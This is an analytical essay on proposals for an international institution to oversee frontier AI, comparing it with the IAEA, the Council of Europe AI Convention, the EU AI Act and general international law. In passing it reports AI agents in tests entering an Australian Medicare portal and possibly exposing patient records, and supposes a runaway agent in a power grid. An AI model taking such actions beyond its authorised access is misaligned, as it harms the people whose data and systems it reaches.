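António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call on the day of its launch and repeated its description of the institution almost word for word. Five days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He can propose the institution to governments but cannot found it himself, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will inherit the one-year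 deadline for safeguards that Guterres set in November.

### The Paris meeting in November

The main follow-up was a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 9 November. About fifty people took part, some by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and Finland, the American treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting therefore included several governments that had not joined the September call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation.

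In the Paris Call, governments, developers and researchers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, using the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. Developers promise to admit qualified independent experts and to set up ways to shut down their models. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

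The Paris Call is more specific about testing than the September text, but more cautious about institutions. ABC Color reports only that the signatories will study a mechanism for international cooperation as part of their work on early warning and incident reports. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her government seems to want cooperation between national institutes rather than an authority above them.

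OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, complained that the text lacks a means of enforcement. The complaint is fair because the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, so a company that broke its promise to admit evaluators would suffer only embarrassment.

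### How the atomic agency works

Stubb personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico. The IAEA has narrower powers than people often imply when they use it as shorthand for a strong inspectorate.

Under its *Statute*, which entered into force in July 1957, the agency helps countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert anything under its safeguards to military purposes. A state's duty to admit inspectors comes from the separate safeguards agreement it signs under the NPT, not from membership alone.

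Article XII of the *Statute* describes inspectors with access "at all times" to places, data and people. But the standard NPT agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities and lets a state reject individual inspectors. Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors in 2023. The agency can request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needs the state's consent. The Additional Protocol widens access in the states that have accepted it.

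Most of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved anything between visits. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$M = B + X - Y - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $E$ is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520. If inspectors measure 517, 3 kilograms are missing, possibly only because of measurement error. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount a state might need to make a first bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month, a goal based on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon.

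If inspectors find a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their nuclear expertise, and the full membership elects the other 22. The board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, with no vetoes and without having to prove that the state diverted anything. Under the standard agreement, it can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion.

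An AI institution would benefit from copying that rule. Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty is unclear about what should happen after inconclusive tests, and a developer can easily make tests inconclusive by withholding data. If the institution could report that it could not verify a claim, obstruction would no longer protect the developer's government from scrutiny.

### What happens after a finding

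The board itself can do little to punish a state. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied, and recommend suspending the state's rights as a member. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council. A resolution there needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, even if it would impose enforcement measures on that member.

Syria's case shows that the veto can prevent Council action even when nobody casts it. In June 2011 the board found, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, that Syria had secretly built a reactor, and reported the case to the Council. Russia and China had voted against the finding, and the Council took no action. Fifteen years later, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced "historic progress" in clarifying Syria's past activities, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia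 nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

Agreement in the Council can also disappear. All five permanent members supported sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. But Russia and China vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions.

Iran's case is the most discouraging. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In a July 2026 interview published by RIA Novosti (*Рафаэль Гросси*, 2026), Grossi said that his inspectors had a formal right of access to the bombed sites, but that in practice access depended on talks between Washington and Tehran. By mid-September the agency had carried out one inspection in Iran in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant.

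The IAEA's routine work gives most countries good evidence that their neighbours are complying, so these cases do not make it a failure. But its ability to deter a determined government depends on the great powers agreeing. An AI agency that reported to the same Council would have the same weakness, made worse because its most important cases would involve permanent members.

### Where AI differs from uranium

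The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers admit IAEA inspectors only under voluntary agreements, and only to sites they choose. An AI agency that exempted the strongest states in the same way would be nearly useless, because it would cover Kenya and Denmark but not the American and Chinese companies that prompted the call for it.

The bookkeeping also works less well for computing, because an inspector who arrives late can still weigh plutonium but can't measure computing that has already been done. This matters when inspectors lose access. Grossi said in July that Iran's uranium was probably still where inspectors had last seen it, because satellites had shown no major movements. Nobody could say the same of a model's weights after a year without inspections, because anyone inside could have copied them onto a few drives.

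A large cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's cap between two monthly checks, so the institution would need to monitor large sites continuously, whatever its formal powers.

The thresholds in the September call concern capabilities, which have no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. Physicists from rival countries can agree on how much plutonium a bomb requires, but evaluators would have to agree on which tests show that a model could, for example, run a cyberattack unaided. They would also need access to the model to run those tests.

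Giving an international agency access to test frontier models may be unlawful. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Most of an international agency's staff would be foreign nationals in any country they visited. Under such an order, those staff could not test the models that mattered most, even with the developer's consent, unless the US government made an exception.

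The NPT's bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for nuclear technology, would also be hard to copy. The second demand in the September call suggests a similar exchange, in which countries that lack expertise and trusted evaluation would receive them. That might persuade Moldova to join, but the United States already has more expertise than the institution could provide.

### Chips as leverage, and a Chinese alternative

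Haydn Belfield offers a stronger inducement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), which describes four institutions, all built on control of compute. States would first regulate their own developers through risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on data centre use and checks before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulatory system. Finally, the United States and its allies could run frontier training in a joint public-private project.

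The agency in this plan could sanction a country without Security Council approval, so no permanent member could veto the decision. If the agency withdrew a country's certificate, exporters would stop shipping chips there. The certificate also gives countries a reason to pass domestic laws, whereas the September call relies on goodwill for this.

However, the sanction is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, so the United States does not need permission to import them. China makes some of its own, already faces American export controls, and would see the agreement as those controls under another name. Belfield hopes the joint project would be less adversarial than a national one, but it would strengthen China's objection, because a Chinese official would see rivals pooling their resources to build the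 most powerful AI. The other three institutions could work without the joint project, and would probably have a better chance of including China.

China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries build their AI capacity, and coordinate strategies and technical standards. Xi Jinping promoted it again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn.

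| Body | Main work | What it could withhold | Who judges violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Checks declared nuclear material; promotes nuclear technology | Technical assistance | Board of 35 states, then the Security Council |
| Institution in the September call | Sets standards, enables verification, convenes states | Nothing specified | Not specified |
| Belfield's agency | Harmonises and monitors national regulation | Access to advanced chips | The agency, through certification |
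| China's organisation | Shares technology; coordinates strategies and standards | Nothing specified | Nobody, as first proposed |

China's plan resembles the IAEA's work promoting nuclear technology, without its inspections. That could attract the many governments that worry more about being left behind than about losing control of a model. The plan would do little about a runaway agent, though shared technical standards could include a format for incident reports. A UN institution that wanted those governments as members would have to compete with China's plan on training and access to computing.

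### Who wants an institution and who resists

The companies such a body would oversee have been among the most vocal in asking for one, at least in general terms. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July, warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

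Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised to match it. Amodei told the UN on 23 September that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

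None of this amounts to support for an inspectorate. Altman's forum would set standards and bring states together, two of the three functions in the September call, but he did not mention the third, verification. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer one set of international tests to dozens of national ones. But outside evaluators with permanent access would give an institution much of what it lacks, if governments required this access and the evaluators could report to the institution.

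Campaigners think the diplomacy is too slow. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but said in *Statement* that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Trump is the main obstacle. After his September summit with Xi, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. His administration had already rejected centralised international control in 2025. A body that tests models and convenes governments would not itself slow anyone down, but an American official could reasonably expect limits to follow.

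China objects less to the UN as a venue than to any slowdown. It voted for the UN's scientific panel, and its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 supports a UN role. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of "technological monopolies" to disrupt supply chains. A pause adopted while American companies lead would preserve their lead, and American chip controls would make it harder for China to catch up afterwards. Amodei is also one of the best-known supporters of those controls, which does not help win China over. China might be more receptive to a proposal that linked slower development to looser chip controls, but the United States would be giving up its strongest source of pressure.

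### Which forum could create it

Stubb told Politico he wanted to keep the options open, so that nobody would reject the institution merely because it belonged to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 would take up the subject, because smaller groups are more focused. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during that presidency. The G20 is a better forum than the G7 because it includes the United States and China. At the G7 in June, Macron argued that democracies should keep advanced AI out of authoritarian hands. But the G20 works by consensus and has no staff to run inspections, so it could at most agree on a mandate.

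The IAEA could be a model for a route between these options. States founded it through its own treaty and linked it to the UN by agreement, rather than making it a UN organ. The *Statute* needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from a list of five countries: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The 20 countries behind the September call would have met the total, but only Canada is on that list. An AI treaty could start with a similar group and reserve board seats for the United States and China. Until they joined, the treaty's organization could train evaluators, agree on tests and collect incident reports from its own members, but it could not inspect most frontier developers.

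Even that would take time. Nearly four years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency in December 1953 and the *Statute*'s entry into force. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, makes delay his main objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that companies would carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against computer intrusion. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end reckless behaviour.

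Spielkamp is right that a prosecutor does not need a treaty to investigate a break-in. But prosecution would not help a government learn what a foreign rival is training, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's courts find out. Governments could pursue both prosecutions and a treaty, and a few convictions might make the companies keener on common international rules.

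## What existing agreements require and what they leave out

Negotiators of any of these treaties could build on existing agreements and law. Governments have adopted one binding convention on AI, which is not yet in force, and issued declarations at four summits. The EU regulates the most capable models by law, and six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. General international law also obliges states to prevent some kinds of harm to one another.

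### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Convention requires each party to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties accept principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and non-discrimination, and each decides how to put them into its own law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the Convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

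Article 16 comes closest to the proposals for frontier AI. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use. They must also consider a ban or moratorium on uses they think are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is much weaker than a red line because each party decides which uses are incompatible and doesn't have to ban even those.

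The Convention's exemptions remove much of what a frontier AI treaty would cover. It excludes national defence entirely, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because these activities are still expected to respect international law, including human rights law. But parties already have those duties, so the Convention adds little to them.

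Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention therefore probably applies to tests like OpenAI's, in which agents entered an Australian Medicare portal and could have exposed patients' records. Even so, it would not have given Australia an earlier warning. Parties must exchange useful information about significant risks "as appropriate", including risks found in research, but the Convention sets no deadline or contact point.

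The Convention's rules for companies are a compromise. Every party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces this treatment of public and private users to the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe. Norway chose to apply the same principles and duties and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. A government that hosts a frontier developer could therefore join and still regulate the developer lightly.

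The Convention's Conference of the Parties could interpret the text, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it would have no inspectors and could not impose penalties. Each party would report to the Conference within two years of joining and set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. A party could leave with three months' notice, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft.

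The Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could in principle add a protocol on frontier AI. That protocol would need its own rules on scope, because the Convention largely leaves out defence and unreleased models, which are central to most of the proposals.

### Two years of signatures and one ratification

The Convention enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported that the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, but the EU was still the only one to have ratified in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni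 könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the Convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified the day after Portfolio's article of 25 September, the wait would have lasted until late December, so the earliest possible date is 1 January 2027.

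China cannot join yet. Only the Council's members, the EU and the other states that took part in the negotiations may sign, and China did not take part. Once the Convention is in force, the Council could invite China to accede, but every party would have to agree.

Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights and can then put off the parliamentary work of ratifying. It may also hesitate because ratification would bring into operation the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually turn vague principles into specific expectations.

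The later treaty records contradict an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), which announced that enough countries had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025. A web page describing "Geneva AI Accords" of 2026 is not evidence that such a treaty exists. A real treaty would have a published text, named signatories and a depositary, the office that records ratifications. Geneva hosted the UN's Global Dialogue and talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, but neither produced a treaty. The Geneva AI Summit is not due until June 2027.

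### Promises made at summits and at the White House

| Summit | Positions of the United States and China | Main promise by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Both signed | Identify shared risks and cooperate on safety research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The United States signed the ministers' statement; China did not | Identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | China signed; the United States did not | Make AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy |
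| New Delhi, February 2026 | Both signed | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, its benefits and trust in it |

None of these declarations is legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul ministers came closest to a measurable commitment when they planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained any thresholds. The two texts that both the United States and China signed avoid numbers and deadlines, which is probably part of the reason both governments could sign.

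Companies promised more than governments did. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, announced at the Seoul summit, 16 developers agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI.

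This commits each company to pause at a red line, but the company sets the line, measures its own distance from it and can move it. Rivals have no right to check the measurement. The companies also said they would share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, which does not help a foreign government whose hospitals are at risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness, though it adds outside auditors. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. The companies also promise internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

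An auditor with contractual access to training and test records might find an intrusion the developer had missed. But the auditor would work for the company, and an American accord gives foreign governments no right to see its findings. Because all the signatories are American, the accord also creates no commitments in China for the US government to verify.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act is the strongest existing law on frontier models. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider then has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model should be exempt from these requirements despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold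 based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

The compute threshold at which the EU begins to presume systemic risk triggers duties but does not limit training. GPT-4 would be above it, while DeepSeek-V3 would be at about a third of it. The MIRI draft would ban training starting at a tenth of that threshold.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The second condition is important for large clusters. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 H100s reach the threshold in

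$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.9\ \text{days}$$

If the two weeks began only then, the run could reach about $5.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP before the notice was due. But a company plans a run of that size in advance, so it should usually know early enough to notify the Commission before training starts, though it does not need permission to begin.

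The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

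These powers are the closest in force to those of an international inspectorate, but they depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and generally exempts research done before a product reaches the market.

### The gap for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Nearest existing commitment | Who is bound | Legally binding? | What the proposals would add |
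|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | US–China agreement to set up an incident channel | The two governments | Probably not | Staffed contact points, a duty to notify with a deadline, rules on assistance |
| Safety observation | UN scientific panel | The panel and UN bodies; no company or state must answer its questions | Not for companies or states | Access to unreleased models, urgent meetings after an alert |
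| Incident classification | EU duty to report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Yes, in the EU | Shared criteria and notice to affected countries |
| Compute limits | EU presumption above $10^{25}$ FLOP | The same providers | Yes, but it imposes duties and no cap | A licence or ban, at levels from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
| Verification | European Commission's power to obtain documents and evaluate models | The same providers | Yes, in the EU | Inspectors in data centres, chip tracking, searches for hidden sites |

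The only AI treaty among the existing agreements is not the nearest commitment in any row of the table. The nearest commitments that are binding are all EU law, and they bind companies. They would not help the United States learn whether a Chinese state laboratory was training a forbidden model, or help China check the United States. Most of the verification schemes are designed to solve that problem.

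### How far general duties reach

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from AI companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. How urgently new rules are needed depends partly on what existing ones can do.

According to an article in Just Security, most existing rules are general or flexible enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has held that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon. Those rules therefore apply to AI without a special treaty.

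The most relevant general duty is to prevent serious harm to other states. In the *Trail Smelter* case (1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged farms in the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about mines in its waters and should have warned the British warships that struck them, although nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines. By analogy, if the US government knew that a company's AI agent was out of control in another country's power grid and did not warn that country, it would probably be breaking international law even though it had not built or released the agent.

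This duty requires states to act diligently, but not to guarantee a result. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court said that a government must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private companies. A break-in alone would not prove that the American government was at fault. Australia would have to show that the government had failed to do what a reasonably careful one would have done.

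The Medicare case shows how difficult that would be. International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own, so Australia would have to base its claim on the US government's supervision. OpenAI did not know about the access in June, and the *Corfu Channel* argument fails without evidence that American officials knew. Australia could argue that the United States should have required developers to monitor their tests, but there is no agreed standard of care for testing AI agents. The harm might also be too slight to support a claim if the agents only looked at some records.

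The duty may not cover digital harm. The UN's International Law Commission drafted articles in 2001 that require a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay", but they are not a treaty and cover only harm with physical causes and effects. A computer fault that opens a dam and floods a valley might qualify, but the copying of medical records would not. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace, but they called this a voluntary norm. Governments still disagree about whether a binding version exists.

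Enforcement is also difficult because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A state can still protest, seek negotiations or, if the breach is clear, respond with proportionate countermeasures. These options may bring compensation or deter another breach, but only after the harm is done.

General duties therefore already cover a government that knows about a grave danger and hides it. They are much weaker in the more likely case, where a company misses an incident and its government learns of it too late. The Soviet Union had a general duty not to harm its neighbours when Chernobyl exploded, but governments still thought they needed a convention specifying whom to notify and what to tell them. The same reasoning applies to AI, where the standard of care is much less developed than it was for reactors in 1986.

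### Why the gap remains

A lack of political will is easy to suggest but hard to test, because it could explain the absence of any treaty. The Council of Europe's Convention offers some evidence for it. Only the EU had ratified the Convention after two years. Neither unready verification nor fear of losing a race with China explains this, because the Convention requires no inspections, sets no caps and exempts defence. Slow parliaments explain part of the delay. But the two nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl entered into force within months, so governments can move faster when they consider a subject urgent, and they apparently have not considered this Convention urgent.

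Rivalry better explains the absence of compute limits, which would require the United States and China to give up something each considers vital. It explains less about incident reporting, since the two countries agreed on a channel despite the rivalry. Their dispute is also only one of several, so resolving it would not settle what other countries want from a treaty. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed why governments in poorer countries perceive AI's risks differently from the few that lead its development.

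Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, so they reject the idea that verification is the obstacle. This is convincing for rules about what a cooperative company does, such as running a required test, because some of the tools already exist. It is less convincing for a low compute cap between rivals, because small hidden sites are hard to find. But governments could adopt a duty to report incidents without solving that problem, so the limits of verification explain only part of the gap in existing agreements.

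The gap may also matter less than treaty supporters think. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) discusses whether international law should govern AI at all. Meanwhile, many governments are regulating it at home. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and rules for particular sectors, while India's 2025 guidelines are not binding. National rules can fit local needs and change quickly, and they could include the duty to monitor tests that was missing in the Medicare case.

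Regional laws can affect companies based elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. This would put pressure on American and Chinese companies even if neither government signed an agreement. It would work best on companies that need foreign customers and hardly at all on military laboratories. A developer could also meet the conditions for the models it sells while running more dangerous ones internally.

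National and regional law is therefore a reasonable way to govern most commercial AI. But it cannot assure one nuclear power about what another is training, and it does not establish whom a government should call abroad in the first hours of an incident. Homeland Security Newswire finds that the present mixture of standards and agreements has narrow scope, limited membership or a lack of enforcement. A post on the German blog Völkerrechtsblog concludes that what is missing is an institution, as it was for nuclear technology before the IAEA. That conclusion seems incomplete, because the Convention already provides for an institution, the Conference of the Parties, which cannot meet until more states ratify.

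Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) describes a slower approach from environmental law, in which states first build shared evidence and accept obligations later. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because scientists agreed, the damage was visible and industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI meets these conditions only partly. The break-ins of 2026 made one kind of danger visible, but experts still disagree about the most serious risks, and a company told to stop training frontier models has no equivalent product to switch to.

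For that reason, rules that don't restrict the product are likely to come first. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, expects comprehensive global regulation to take years even if governments eventually agree, and thinks emergency safeguards may be the minimum they can accept now. A binding duty to report serious incidents would be one such safeguard. It would not limit training, and it would give other governments the warning that neither the Convention nor the general duty to prevent harm reliably provides.
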